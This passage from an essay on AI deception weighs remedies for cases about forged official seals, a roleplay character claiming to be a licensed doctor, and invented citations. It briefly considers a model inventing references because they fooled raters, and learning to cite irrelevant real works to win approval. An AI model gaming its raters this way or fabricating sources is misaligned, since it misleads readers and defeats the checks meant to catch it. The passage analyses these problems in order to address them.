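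Filtering works less well for seals that users request, because people have good reasons to want a picture of a seal. Developers can have the model refuse instead, but the request in *Letter* is the same whether the user wants to fool a school or make a film prop. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for an official letter with a seal and 50 mean to pass it off as real. Refusing everyone stops at most 50 misuses and turns away 950 film-makers, teachers and template designers. Those 50 could still ask for a plain letter and a round blue emblem separately, then combine them.

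The model would often do better to draw the seal of an invented town, or to print "SPECIMEN" across the real one. An invented seal is usually enough for a film-maker, but not for someone who needs to convince a particular school. The housing office would lose little, since it already has its own seal. A signed record or hidden watermark identifying the picture as AI-generated would not change how it looks, but would help only recipients who check for it.

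For *Doctor*, a company could have software scan a character's messages for licence numbers and replace them with a notice that no human doctor is answering. This would spoil some stories, and it would miss a character who says "Yes, I'm licensed" without giving a number. If the model instead stepped out of the role whenever a user asked about qualifications, it would catch both kinds of claim. The company could make an exception for users who wrote the character.

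### Remedies that don't depend on the definition

Copying references from a database can keep invented ones from reaching and misleading readers, so it is worthwhile under every definition of deception, whether the model would have invented an article from habit, to persuade the user, or because invented articles had once fooled its raters. Deleting references that fail a lookup and removing watermarked pictures before training are worthwhile for the same reason.

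These remedies differ in whether they change the model itself. If software removes invented references only from finished answers, the model still has the habit of inventing them, and anyone who runs it without the software will see them. Under a function-based definition, that habit could still be deceptive if it arose because invented references misled raters. Applying the same checks during training, before raters see an answer, would keep invented references from earning approval. The model might then learn to cite real but irrelevant works, so raters would also need to see the passage cited as support.

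Changing a model's aims is a less complete fix, because a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade anyone could still invent articles out of habit.

For references, the best combination is therefore to have software copy the entry and show the sentence meant to support the claim, with "no source found" as an acceptable answer. The reader in *Reference* could then see whether the article mentions sleep without finding it first. Some quoted sentences will still not support the claim, but a reader can catch that error on the page.
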